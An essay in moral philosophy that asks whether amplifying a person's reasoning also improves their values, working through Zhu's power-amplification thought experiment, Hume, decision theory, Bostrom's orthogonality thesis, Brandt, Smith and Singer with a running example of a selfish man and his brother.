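# Does improving human reasoning also improve the values it serves?

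## The question and the terms it needs

More time, better information, or a good teacher or adviser can make a person's conclusions more accurate and their plans more effective. Moral philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether such help also changes what the person wants, and in particular whether it leads them to give up selfish or cruel desires. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to improve decisions by improving the reasoning behind them, including ethics teachers and some AI safety researchers, who have proposed starting from one human's judgment and scaling it up.

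A 2018 thought experiment by Alex Zhu gives the question an extreme form. Zhu, who writes as zhukeepa on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, asked readers to imagine a button that makes one human being, chosen by whoever pushes it, a quadrillion times more powerful. That person would gain faster thought, higher intelligence and far greater resources, enough to easily overpower the rest of the world, though Zhu did not specify the exact mix. He then invited readers to consider different people in the role.

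Zhu's own intuition was that some choices of whom to amplify would be catastrophic and others might be fine. He found this interesting because every candidate has a human genome, grew up in a human society and almost certainly cares about the future of humanity. He worried that the amplified person might fall into an epistemic pit, meaning a wrong conclusion that a reasoner would take a very long time to escape, if they ever did. He also worried that the person might do something terrible and irreversible, such as a genocide, perhaps without realising it. He attributed both risks to a lack of "metaphilosophical competence", which he defined in the comments under a companion post, *My take on agent foundations* (2018), as a blend of rationality and skill at philosophy.

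Both worries are about bad thinking. A teenager in a black mood might use the power to kill everyone, and Zhu thinks the teenager isn't yet a competent enough thinker to have it. One commenter objected that the thought experiment combines two different fears. People might hesitate to push the button because of a candidate's values (he is selfish, say, or a sociopath) or because of how he makes decisions. Amplification may well fix the decision-making, but it probably won't fix the values. Another commenter doubted that the candidates share a concern for humanity in any useful sense. A tenth-century monk might hope that judgement day comes soon, and a warlord might hope that his tribe conquers many others. Both care about the future of some humans, and neither has obviously made a reasoning error that a faster brain would catch.

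Zhu denied that values and decision-making can be separated, because he thought people's values often grow out of how they make decisions. A selfish man, for example, helps create the cold world he believes he is responding to. Much of the thread was about how many people could safely take the role, but that depends on whether amplification also improves values. If it repairs only decision-making, the outcome depends almost entirely on who is chosen.

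### A selfish man with a credit card

A less dramatic case makes the terms easier to define. Frank has $5,000 in a savings account that pays 2 per cent a year, and he owes $5,000 on a credit card that charges 22 per cent. He pays the card interest every month and leaves the savings alone because he thinks he shouldn't touch them. Over a year the card costs him $1,100 and the account earns him $100, so he loses $1,000. Frank is also selfish. When his brother Dan asks to borrow $300 to fix his car, Frank says no, feels slightly guilty, and forgets about it by dinner.

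Frank's values are what he wants or cares about for its own sake, rather than as a means. His own comfort is one of them, but money is not, because he wants it for what it buys. He hardly values Dan's welfare, though his twinge of guilt may show that he cares about it a little. Frank's decision procedure is the way he forms beliefs, weighs options and chooses, given those values. It includes his rule about savings and his habit of not reading card statements.

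A decision error is a choice that serves the chooser's own values worse than another they could have made with the information they had or could have got. Keeping the card debt is a clear example, since Frank would rather have the $1,000 and the interest rates are printed on his statements. The clause about information excludes bad luck. If Frank had put his money in a sound bank that collapsed without warning, he would have lost it without making an error. Refusing Dan is not an error on the facts so far, however unattractive it looks to others, because the definition refers to the chooser's own values.

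Amplification is any procedure that gives a person's deliberation more time, copies, helpers, information or computing power. Zhu's button is probably the most extreme version anyone will propose, and an hour with a debt adviser is a mild one. The adviser would get Frank to pay off the card that afternoon, but a lesson on compound interest has no bearing on Dan. This illustrates the commenter's objection, because the session makes Frank better at pursuing the values he already has but doesn't improve them.

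Decision theory has a compact way to write this down. An agent gives each possible state of the world, s, a probability P(s). It gives the result of each act a in that state a utility U(a, s), a number for how much it wants that result. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = sum over all states s of P(s) × U(a, s)

U represents the agent's values. The decision procedure covers the rest: where P comes from, how many acts the agent considers, and whether it calculates the sum correctly. Frank never compared the two interest rates, so his mistake was in the search and the arithmetic. The commenter who raised the objection used "values" in nearly this sense, to mean what an agent is maximising. On that reading, amplification improves P, widens the search and corrects the sum, but doesn't change U.

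The formula can't settle the matter, though, because it takes U as given and has no term for where U came from. A real person may not have a stable U. The commenter granted much of this, writing that decision-making can affect values, depending on the agent's design, and that how far it does so in humans is a question of psychology.

### Better by whose standard?

Suppose a year of reading and good advice did change what Frank cares about. Whether his new values are better depends on the standard used to judge them, and people who argue about this often switch standards without noticing.

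One way to judge a change in Frank's values is to ask whether he would welcome it today. It is hard for a new value to pass this test. If Frank came to care about Dan, he would hand over $300 that he would now rather keep, so he has a reason to stay as he is. The exception is a person who has wants about his own wants, like a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes. If Frank is lonely and would like to be a warmer man, then growing fond of his brother counts as an improvement even by this test.

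Another way is to ask about Frank's values on reflection, the values he would hold after an idealised process of learning and thinking. A change is an improvement if it brings him closer to those. How idealised the process has to be is disputed, and two participants in the LessWrong thread discovered that they had been using the phrase differently. One had in mind a person who has somehow cleared out every epistemic pit and then thought for a long time with the explicit aim of finding out what they value, while the other meant something looser. On a loose enough reading, Frank's values on reflection are more or less whatever he settles on, but on the strict reading he could think for a thousand years, feel sure of himself, and still not have found them.

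One can also judge Frank by a standard that doesn't depend on him, such as moral truths, if there are any, or the interests of everyone his choices affect. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, rely on a similar idea when they question whether human preferences are the right target for AI systems. They point out that humans include sociopaths and sadists. A sadist's preferences may be perfectly consistent, and he may be content with them, so objecting to them requires a standard other than his own approval.

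A single change can be an improvement by one of these standards and a decline by another. Suppose Frank thinks over his twinge of guilt with plenty of help, concludes that it is a leftover from his mother's scolding and has no authority over him, and stops feeling it. Today's Frank is glad to be rid of it, and his values on reflection may not include it either. But the guilt was the only thing in Frank that worked in Dan's favor, so by any standard that counts Dan's interests, Frank's values have got worse. If Frank instead comes to care about Dan for Dan's own sake, an outsider will call it progress and today's Frank may well call it a loss. Nobody can say whether Frank's values on reflection would include that care without knowing where his reflection would lead.

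One commenter in the LessWrong thread guessed that about 90 per cent of adults, if something kept them sane, would be good at achieving their goals after amplification, even if the goal was an authoritarian regime that lasts forever. This commenter expected such people to think more, learn more and settle on new goals, and accepted that the result could be catastrophic for humanity, though not for the person who got the power. Another commenter replied that it might be catastrophic for that person too, and that the person might never notice. Suppose the dictator's values on reflection would be much like everyone else's, but he never reaches them. Then he has succeeded by his present values but failed by the values he would hold on reflection, and humanity has a permanent tyranny. The two commenters agreed that the regime would be a disaster for the rest of the world. They disagreed about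 how likely people are to end up with what they would want on reflection, which is easy to mistake for a disagreement about whether tyranny is bad.

### Behaviour, belief and values

Evidence on this question is easy to misread because changes in what people do, in what they think and in what they care about can look alike from outside.

In the $300 example, suppose the debt adviser asks how Frank gets to work and learns that Dan drives him for free. Without Dan's car, Frank would spend $15 a day on taxis, so after twenty working days he would be out the same $300, with no loan to collect. Frank lends the money. His refusal was a decision error after all, since he knew about the lifts but hadn't connected them to the loan. His behaviour now looks kind, but it changed because he revised his belief about what the car is worth to him. His values are the same, and if he bought his own car next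 month he would go back to saying no. Somebody who saw only the loan might mistakenly report that clearer thinking had made Frank generous.

Beliefs can also change while conduct stays the same. In the comments under *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu claimed that enough philosophical competence would let a person work out what it means to act rationally, and would also cause the person to act that way. A commenter accepted the first claim but rejected the second. Suppose a simple robot built to do one thing were given a philosophy module connected only to a loudspeaker. Correct conclusions would come out of the loudspeaker, but the robot would behave as before. Similarly, Frank could read a book on ethics, become convinced that he ought to help his brother, say so, and still give him no money.

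The hardest cases are those where behaviour improves but people disagree about why. A commenter on the button thought experiment gave slavery as an example of an epistemic pit that humanity had slowly climbed out of. Someone else objected that the error was moral, not epistemic, because people who accepted slavery simply had different values from ours. Another commenter replied that whatever would bring a slaveholder to empathise is mostly epistemic, since reading the fear in another person's eyes is a skill, and someone who learns it will treat slaves differently.

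Perhaps so, but the changed treatment doesn't show which of the two was right about values. The slaveholder may have cared about suffering all along and failed to see it in front of him, in which case he has corrected a belief, or he may have begun to care about people who meant nothing to him before. The skill doesn't guarantee kindness either, since a torturer also reads fear well. The example does show that the same lesson can have opposite effects on two people, depending on what each already cared about.

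In an experiment, a count of donations is evidence about behaviour. Answers to a question about what people ought to do are evidence about belief, or at least about what people are willing to put on a form. Values are harder to measure, because the researcher has to vary how much people gain from being kind and see whether they stay kind when they gain nothing. With Frank, that would mean waiting until he has his own car and then having Dan ask again.

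### Three positions

One position holds that reasoning serves Frank's values without changing them, so better thinking makes him richer, but kinder only where kindness is profitable. The main rival position holds that reasoning corrects values, and that if Frank thought well enough for long enough, his selfishness would give way, much as his rule about savings did. Zhu held that nobody can separate Frank's reasoning from his values, because how the world responds to each shapes the other.

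## The view that reasoning serves values and leaves them as they are

### Hume's argument

The classic case for this view is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume attacked the common opinion that people are virtuous to the extent that they let reason overrule their passions. By passions he meant desires and emotions of every kind, including mild ones. He argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can't hold back a passion.

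Hume started from what people use reasoning for. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Reasoning about causes works the same way. The prospect of pleasure or pain makes a person want something or shrink from it, and the person then reasons about what would bring it about. If he were indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that one produces the other wouldn't move him. Hume concluded that the push comes from desire and reasoning only directs it. Reason therefore can't restrain a desire, because only an opposite push could do that and reason has none of its own.

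Hume also argued that a passion can't contradict the facts. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a passion doesn't represent anything. Being angry is a state, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall.

Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person has chosen means that won't achieve his end. In both cases the fault lies in the judgment, and the passion gives way once the person sees the mistake. Hume might long for a fruit he supposes to be delicious, but he would stop longing for it as soon as someone convinced him that it wasn't. Without such a mistake, a passion can't be unreasonable. Hume therefore made the notorious claim that a man who would let the whole world be destroyed to save himself a scratched finger is not being unreasonable. He added that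 it is no more contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, so the argument doesn't favour selfishness over generosity.

Hume could also explain why reflection often seems to make people kinder. He thought some desires are so calm that people mistake them for reason, and he counted benevolence and kindness to children among them. Suppose a father wants to hit his son, waits ten minutes and no longer wants to. He will probably say that he came to his senses. On Hume's account, he loved the boy all along, and the delay let that affection outweigh his anger. More time to think can therefore change which of his existing desires a person acts on, and an observer could easily mistake this for a change in his values.

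### Evidence changes probabilities, not utilities

Expected-utility theory makes Hume's division precise, because it keeps the probabilities P(s) apart from the utilities U(a, s). When new evidence e arrives, the agent revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(s given e) = P(e given s) × P(s) / P(e)

No utility appears in the rule, so evidence has no route by which to change one.

Suppose Frank cares only about his own money and Dan will never repay the $300. If the repair lasts, Dan will drive Frank to work for forty days, saving him $600 in taxi fares and leaving him $300 ahead. If the car breaks down again at once, Frank is $300 behind. He puts the chance that the repair lasts at 0.4, so lending is worth 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 300 = −$60. Refusing is worth $0, so he refuses. After a mechanic looks at the car, Frank raises his estimate to 0.9. Lending is now worth 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 300 =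 $240, so he lends the money. The possible gain and loss are still $300 each, and neither depends on Dan's welfare.

The theory also implies that information never makes such an agent worse off on average. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard measure of information's value as the expected value of the best decision made with it minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. If the mechanic could tell Frank for certain whether the repair would last, Frank would lend only if it would. That plan has an expected value of 0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $0 = $120, compared with $0 if he decides without the inspection, so he should pay up to $120 for it.

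Bostrom notes that the result depends on idealisations, for instance that the agent doesn't value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake. It also depends on the agent's utilities staying the same. If a morning at the garage might leave Frank fond of his brother, the guarantee no longer holds, because his utilities might change while he is there.

### A selfish player learns the rules

Better reasoning can serve one person's values perfectly and leave everyone else worse off. Imagine four strangers who play a game once, choose at the same moment and never meet again. Each starts with 20 units of money and can put any amount into a common pool. Every unit in the pool pays 0.4 to each of the four players, so a player ends with:

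20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the total contributed by all four

Each unit put into the pool produces 1.6 units for the group but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If all four give 10, each ends with 26 (20 − 10 + 0.4 × 40).

One of the four is selfish and gave his 10 by mistake, because he thought the whole 1.6 came back to him. Experimenters have tried to measure how much of the giving in such games comes from this kind of confusion. After someone explains the rules and lets him choose again, he gives nothing and ends with 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32, while each of the others ends with 22. He gains 6, and the other three lose 12 in total.

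Now suppose a different player in the same position values each unit of other people's money at w times a unit of her own, so that w = 1 would mean she values them equally. Each unit she gives costs her 0.6 and brings the other three players a total of 1.2, so giving is worthwhile by her own values when 1.2 × w is greater than 0.6, or w is above 0.5. If her w is 0.6 and she gave 10 only because she thought that was the limit, she gives 20 after the same explanation of the rules.

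| What happens | Player who had the rules explained | Each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 10 | 26 | 26 | 104 |
| The selfish player corrects his mistake and gives 0 | 32 | 22 | 98 |
| The caring player corrects her mistake and gives 20 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| All four are selfish, understand the rules and give 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

In the last row, everyone does worse than when all four give 10, even by their own selfish standards. Yet none of them has made a decision error, because a selfish player loses 0.6 on every unit he gives, whatever the others do. Teaching people the rules helps the group only if they care enough about one another.

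### Villains who make no mistakes

The philosopher Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula" is a counterexample to the idea that enough reflection would expose a contradiction in what any selfish or cruel person wants. This version of the Roman emperor wants to make others suffer, and his judgments about what to do are all consistent with one another. We can suppose that he also knows all the facts, including how much his victims suffer.

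Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, draws on the philosopher G. E. Moore for reasoning that supports such a case. Two people could agree on every fact of empirical science and still disagree about what is worth wanting. The one who is wrong needn't be ignorant of anything, and needn't have misunderstood a concept or made a mistake in logic. Gibbard still considers torture for fun so clearly wrong that it hardly needs saying. He adds that knowledge guides action well only in a creature with suitable aims, so knowing where a lion is won't help an animal that reacts by trying to pet it.

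The philosopher Sharon Street draws a stronger conclusion. Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that, for Street, a person has a reason to do something when the judgment that it is a reason survives scrutiny by the person's other judgments about reasons. Caligula's judgments in favor of torture survive this scrutiny, so on her view he has conclusive reasons to torture people. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, holds that some moral judgments are true from every possible point of view, so Caligula would be wrong even by his own standards. Street denies this. She thinks people's reasons are alike only because people happen to share a human nature.

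Street's paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) discusses a milder eccentric invented by Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but Street thought it seemed less irrational when she imagined the man in detail.

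*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes Street's argument in order to dispute it. If a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays starts to care about it when Tuesday begins, his Tuesday self will try to undo his earlier self's plans, and the case becomes more like a quarrel between two people. So Street imagines Indy, a man whose indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. He feels the pain but stays detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals, so he doesn't really suffer and his preference seems fairly sane.

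Chappell replies that Indy may simply be avoiding suffering, which in his case never happens on Tuesdays. We could test this by offering him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will mistake for a Wednesday, so that he won't detach himself, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he picks the Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he picks the Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is just as irrational as he seemed before.

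This is a good objection to Street's way of making Indy look reasonable. It is a weaker objection to the view that reasoning leaves values as they are, because Chappell relies on an intuition that the preference for Tuesday is irrational and finds no contradiction in the man who has it. The man doesn't share that intuition, and a better memory and a thousand years to think wouldn't give it to him unless he already had some inclination toward it.

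Coherence does rule out some combinations of preferences or beliefs. A coherent person can't prefer wine to beer, beer to water and water to wine, or think that rain tomorrow is 70 per cent likely and a dry day 50 per cent likely. Most real villains would probably be incoherent in a more personal way, because their own moral attitudes conflict. For example, a cruel man who can't bear to see a dog beaten, and who believes that the dog's pain is what makes the beating wrong, contradicts himself when he enjoys the beating of a slave. He can remove the contradiction by pitying the slave, which would make him kinder. But he can also remove it without becoming kinder, by hardening himself towards the dog or by deciding that pain was never what bothered him.

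On this view, even the wish to be coherent depends on what else a person wants. Bostrom points out that a person whose probabilities don't add up can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but that someone who never bets has little to lose by leaving such inconsistencies alone.

### What the orthogonality thesis covers

Bostrom extended the point to all kinds of minds, though he was mainly concerned with artificial ones. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and by final goals he means what this discussion calls values. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted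 to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is compatible with Hume's theory but doesn't require it. Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, but says a brilliant planner might still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He likewise says that Parfit may be right to call the man who ignores future Tuesdays irrational, but that such a man could still plan superbly.

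Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, so it can reveal only so much about people. Height and weight can also vary freely among possible bodies, but tall people tend to be heavier. Similarly, clever and cruel minds may be possible even if learning more about others tends to make human beings care about them. Bostrom himself describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, and remarks that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would look nearly identical side by side. If Zhu pushed his button, he would be choosing from that cluster. The orthogonality thesis implies that an amplified Caligula is possible, but we can't infer from it how many living people would turn into one.

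### Does the separation describe people?

The mathematics of decision theory supports this view less than it seems to. Decision theorists have proved that if a person's choices follow certain rules of consistency, those choices can be represented as if the person were combining probabilities and utilities. This doesn't show that the brain stores beliefs and values separately, or that evidence changes only the beliefs.

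A person's choices may not even show which part is belief and which is value. Before the mechanic's visit, Frank gave the repair a 0.4 chance of lasting, with $300 to gain and $300 to lose. Suppose Greg gives it a 0.6 chance, but values a good repair at only 200 and, because he hates looking like a fool, counts paying for a useless one as a loss of 450. Frank weighs an expected gain of 0.4 × 300 = 120 against an expected loss of 0.6 × 300 = 180. Greg gets the same totals, from 0.6 × 200 = 120 and 0.4 × 450 = 180. Both men refuse, and if they weigh the mechanic's evidence in the same way, both will change their minds at the same point. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever state of the world produces it, but that is an assumption about people, and Greg violates it. A broader theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour leads to a similar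 difficulty.

A defender of this view can also explain away any apparent change in values. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. That love seems to be a new value, but the defender can reply that this person always wanted to be a loving parent and that the child only provided the opportunity. This may be true, but the same reply works for every change in what anyone has ever cared about. If no possible change could count against the claim that values stay fixed, we can't learn anything from it about how people behave.

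Some evidence also suggests that reasoning and feeling mix more than Hume allowed. Gibbard describes a flash of resentment at someone who has taken the piece of cake he wanted. When he reflects that the other person had as much right to it as he did, the resentment may subside. Hume would say that the resentment rested on a false belief. But the belief was about who was entitled to the cake, and Gibbard thinks that judging a feeling to be unwarranted is more like planning not to feel it than like describing a fact. If he is right, people can reason their way out of a feeling without correcting a factual mistake.

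The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work Gibbard discusses, seems to agree with Hume only in part. He argues that people mostly jump to moral conclusions by emotional intuition and then argue for them like lawyers. But he accepts that reasoning can work when people have enough time and mental capacity, want to be accurate, and have no prior judgment to defend. Amplification would supply the time and capacity, though not necessarily the wish to be accurate. How people argue today is therefore weak evidence about what they would do with far more help.

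Even "better reasoning" may not mean the same thing for everyone. Guardo imagines a woman, Shannon, who usually accepts what the evidence makes likely, except when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. He argues that if reasons for belief depend on a person's starting point in the way Street thinks reasons for action do, Shannon may have no reason to accept the depressing conclusion. Her standards of reasoning would then partly reflect her values, so a tutor who tried to correct those standards would be interfering with her values too.

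Defenders can still claim that reasoning and values are separate at least in an ideal reasoner. Someone with a complete and stable set of utilities, who updates by Bayes' rule and never runs short of time, will not change those utilities by thinking. Such a person will also usually resist any change to them because, as Bostrom argues, an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

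This reply is sound, but much of its conclusion is built into the description of the reasoner. Korsgaard would deny that anyone who reasoned ideally could have Caligula's utilities. And no actual person fits the description, since most people have never compared more than a tiny fraction of the outcomes they might care about. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. Amplification might turn someone like Frank into a reasoner whose values no longer change, but he would have to settle many of them along the way, and the mathematics of the finished reasoner doesn't cover how he would do that.

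## The view that better reasoning corrects values

If Frank's values are partly unsettled, long, well-informed thinking might settle them in almost any direction. But some philosophers expect it to weaken selfish and cruel desires more than generous ones, because selfish and cruel desires tend to depend on ignorance or on excuses that don't hold up.

### Looking hard at the facts

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed a test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly pictures information that bears on a desire, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Nobody may praise or scold him while he does this, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the desire. Brandt called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy and defined a rational desire as one that would survive it.

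Brandt borrowed the mechanism from the psychology of conditioning, which holds that people acquire many likes and dislikes by association and can lose them when the association stops. A child bitten by one bad-tempered dog may fear all dogs for life, but repeatedly picturing ordinary dogs accurately might gradually remove the fear. Generalising from an untypical case was one of four faults Brandt looked for. He was also suspicious of desires that rest on false beliefs, attitudes that children adopt from the people around them without any experience of the thing itself (such as contempt for manual work), and cravings that early deprivation has made excessive.

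Frank might have a fault of that last kind. Suppose money often ran out in his childhood, and he refuses Dan partly because he still dreads parting with it, though he is no longer in danger of running out. If he kept picturing how losing $300 would affect him now, the dread might fade, and his slight guilt about Dan might then be enough to get the car fixed.

The debt adviser told Frank something he hadn't noticed, but cognitive psychotherapy can also work on facts that a person already accepts. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper imagines a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying of lung cancer, but sixty feels too far away to worry about. If facts and logic can extinguish her desire to start smoking, they do so without telling her anything new. Bayes' rule doesn't account for this, because someone who is already certain of a fact learns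 nothing from reviewing it. If reviewing it still changes what people want, their values depend on what they attend to as well as on what they believe.

David Velleman (1988) objected to the instruction to picture the facts vividly. People have to represent a fact in some way to confront it, and they can represent the same fact in many ways. Frank could read a good description of Dan's two-hour bus journey or watch a film of it. Both might be accurate and vivid, yet he might want different things depending on which he chose. Brandt can't choose between them by asking which has the better effect on Frank, since that would bring in the value judgments Brandt meant to keep out. So there may be no single answer to what Frank would want once he had faced the facts.

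A defender of Brandt could reply that some desires would fade under every accurate presentation, and that the test works for those. This seems right about the dread of dogs and may be right about some hatreds, but the test would not give a result for many other desires.

The test does not favour kindness in particular, either. Brandt saw that affection for one's mother and a liking for Christmas carols also grew out of associations, and that enough therapy might conceivably weaken them too. To limit this problem, he condemned only desires that actually would fade. He also hoped that people who had been through the therapy would choose to live under a moral code that maximised everyone's welfare. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper argues that this choice depends mainly on whether the person was already benevolent, and little on the therapy. A self-interested person may like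 a society in which people return favours, but Piper denies that he must therefore want one that maximises happiness, at least where one person's gain is another's loss.

Learning a fact can still change a basic desire by way of other desires. *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999) describes a man who loves dangerous sports and discovers that they frighten his family. He might try to lose his taste for the thrill, because he cares more about his family. He wanted the thrill for its own sake, so losing the taste for it would be a real change in his values. But the discovery wouldn't have moved him if he hadn't already cared about his family.

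### Would everyone come to want the same things?

Brandt's test could leave two people with opposite desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made the bolder claim that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes using imagination and working out means to ends, but Smith put most weight on what he called systematic justification. A person looks for more general desires that would make sense of his particular ones, and adds or drops desires until the whole set is coherent.

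Hubin gives an example that fits Smith's view. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. When they try to make their desires systematic, they can't find a difference between friends and strangers that they would be willing to call relevant, so both come to want everyone to flourish.

Hume would ask how a conclusion about strangers could produce a desire to help them. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains how he thought this could happen. On his account, someone who believes that something is worth wanting for its own sake, but doesn't want it, is to that extent incoherent. So when an argument changes a coherent person's belief about what is worth wanting, their desire changes too. Smith expected moral arguments to improve as religious thinking declined and people became better at criticism. Beliefs about what is worth wanting would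 then converge, and desires would follow.

Smith needed this agreement to hold for every possible reasoner, not only for human beings. If everyone alive happened to want only as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be an accident. But his evidence came from human history. He pointed out that moral argument tends to bring people into agreement and has helped end disputes that once looked hopeless.

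Sobel doubts that this history supports Smith. Many of the arguments that produced agreement were bad, relied on religious authority, or addressed people who were in no position to object. Much of the argument also took place among people who already shared a moral vocabulary, and argument can reveal existing agreement without creating any. Sobel says that Smith needs cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because the reasoning was good.

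The hardest cases for Smith are flawless reasoners with terrible aims, like Gibbard's Caligula. Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, gives the example of the Daleks, aliens from the television series *Doctor Who* who are brilliant logicians and chess players and want above all to conquer territory and exterminate everyone else. Gilbert Harman had offered a more ordinary example, a successful criminal who doesn't mind harming people outside his organisation, and who has considered the arguments and made no error. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's answer to this case was inadequate.

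Even decent people who made their desires more systematic might not end up with the same ones. Hubin imagines wanting strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. He could tidy this up by wanting all the berries and neither citrus fruit, but it's hard to say what mistake he would be correcting. There may also be several equally good ways to make desires systematic. Two people who disagree slightly about how steeply to tax high incomes might each look for a general principle and end up much further apart, one wanting a radically equal society and the other a free market. Overton (1996), reviewing an article in which Smith defended the same method, adds that a more unified set of desires may be available even though no one is rationally required to adopt it.

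Smith now accepts that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises and rejects them for reasons that satisfy him. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who judges conduct by principles that people could justify to one another. Smith can't say which of them started from bad premises unless he already knows what is worth wanting, and he had hoped to learn that from the convergence. In 1994 he blamed such failures to converge on groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he concedes that he never managed to define either without the same circularity.

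Smith replaces the old argument with a narrower one, which starts from what an agent is. A parasite can be a better or worse parasite, depending on how well it lives off its host, and Smith thinks agents can likewise be better or worse at being agents. An ideal agent does what it has reason to do, and would still have done so if its circumstances had been somewhat different. If an agent simply pursues whatever he happens to want, his later self may undo his plans, and other people may block them. He is safe from other people only if their desires happen to fit with his, he can dominate them, or he never meets them. Agents would be much more secure if they all wanted everyone to be able to learn and to pursue their own desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone doing so. Smith concludes that an agent who lacks these two desires is defective.

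On this account, ideal agents would share the desires to help and not to interfere, but could differ about everything else. Smith once thought he had to fit tastes into this convergence, so he treated a preference for beer over wine as part of a person's circumstances. He now says he was wrong to worry about tastes. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, derives two moral principles to weigh against each other, one resembling a rule about how to treat people and the other an instruction to produce good results.

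A selfish man can object that most of the security in Smith's picture comes from other people's restraint, which he can want without wanting to be restrained himself. The person who has just received Zhu's quadrillionfold increase in power is an even harder case for Smith, because he really can dominate everyone. Smith would say that this man succeeds only because he happens to be strong, and that he would have been thwarted in many similar situations. The man can agree, and admit that he is a poor example of an agent, without minding.

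Even if reasoning led everyone to the same values, the result might not be good. Some people would have to end up very far from where they began, and Lenman points out that they could be us. A rationalist has to believe that humans and Daleks could settle their differences by argument, but can't promise that the Daleks would lose. Lenman thinks that if they won, we would rightly lose interest in what reason required. Smith replied in *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999) that Lenman's criticisms missed their target and that his opposition to rationalism was itself implausible. Still, anyone who hopes that reflection will reform a tyrant needs it to lead to humane values, and agreement alone doesn't guarantee that.

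### Giving reasons to other people

Peter Singer's argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) starts from the fact that people live in groups and have to defend what they do. Suppose Frank is moving house and tells his brother Dan, "You should help me, because I'm your brother." Frank can't just say that it would suit him, because Dan has no reason to put Frank's interests above his own. Frank needs a reason that holds no matter who gives it, which means Dan can use the same reason to ask Frank for help when his car breaks down.

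Singer thought the same pressure pushes people to extend their concern beyond their families and tribes. Someone who puts his own group first has to tell outsiders why its interests count for more, and "because they're ours" is a reason the outsiders can give too. Unless he can find a relevant difference, he has to give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone his conduct affects, including, Singer argued, animals that can suffer. Singer compared starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator, because people can't tell beforehand how far either will take them.

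A consistent egoist can avoid impartial concern for others in several ways. Frank could offer Dan a case of beer for his help without saying what anyone should do. He could hire movers and ask his brother for nothing. He could give impartial reasons without believing them, and he would presumably get better at this as he got cleverer. He could also accept a rule that everyone should look after their own interests. This rule treats the two brothers alike but doesn't require Frank to care about Dan. Frank would have a reason not to promote it, since he is better off if other people are generous, but he can accept it without telling anyone.

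In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick identified how an egoist can escape the argument for valuing other people's happiness. If the egoist claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he has to admit that other people's happiness is good from that point of view too. But he can avoid this by claiming only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. The argument doesn't apply to that claim, because it isn't about what is good from the point of view of the universe.

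Singer doesn't claim that logic alone can defeat such a man. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he conceded that no answer to the question "Why act morally?" will give everyone an overwhelming reason to do so. His case depends more on human psychology. Most people want to think their conduct is justified, and once they are used to asking for reasons, they find it hard to stop where it suits them.

This is plausible for people who have to live with one another, but less so for someone who doesn't need anybody's cooperation. Zhu's button would make a person a far better reasoner, but it would also free him from the need to justify himself to others, and Singer himself holds that impartial reasoning began with that need.

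### Cleverer people with more dangerous tools

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu started a more practical dispute in 2008 with *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*. They considered drugs, implants and genetic changes that would make people cleverer. These would speed up scientific progress, which makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Harming people is also generally easier than helping them, since one person can kill many others but rarely has the chance to save as many. A few malevolent people could therefore cause a catastrophe even if everyone else behaved well.

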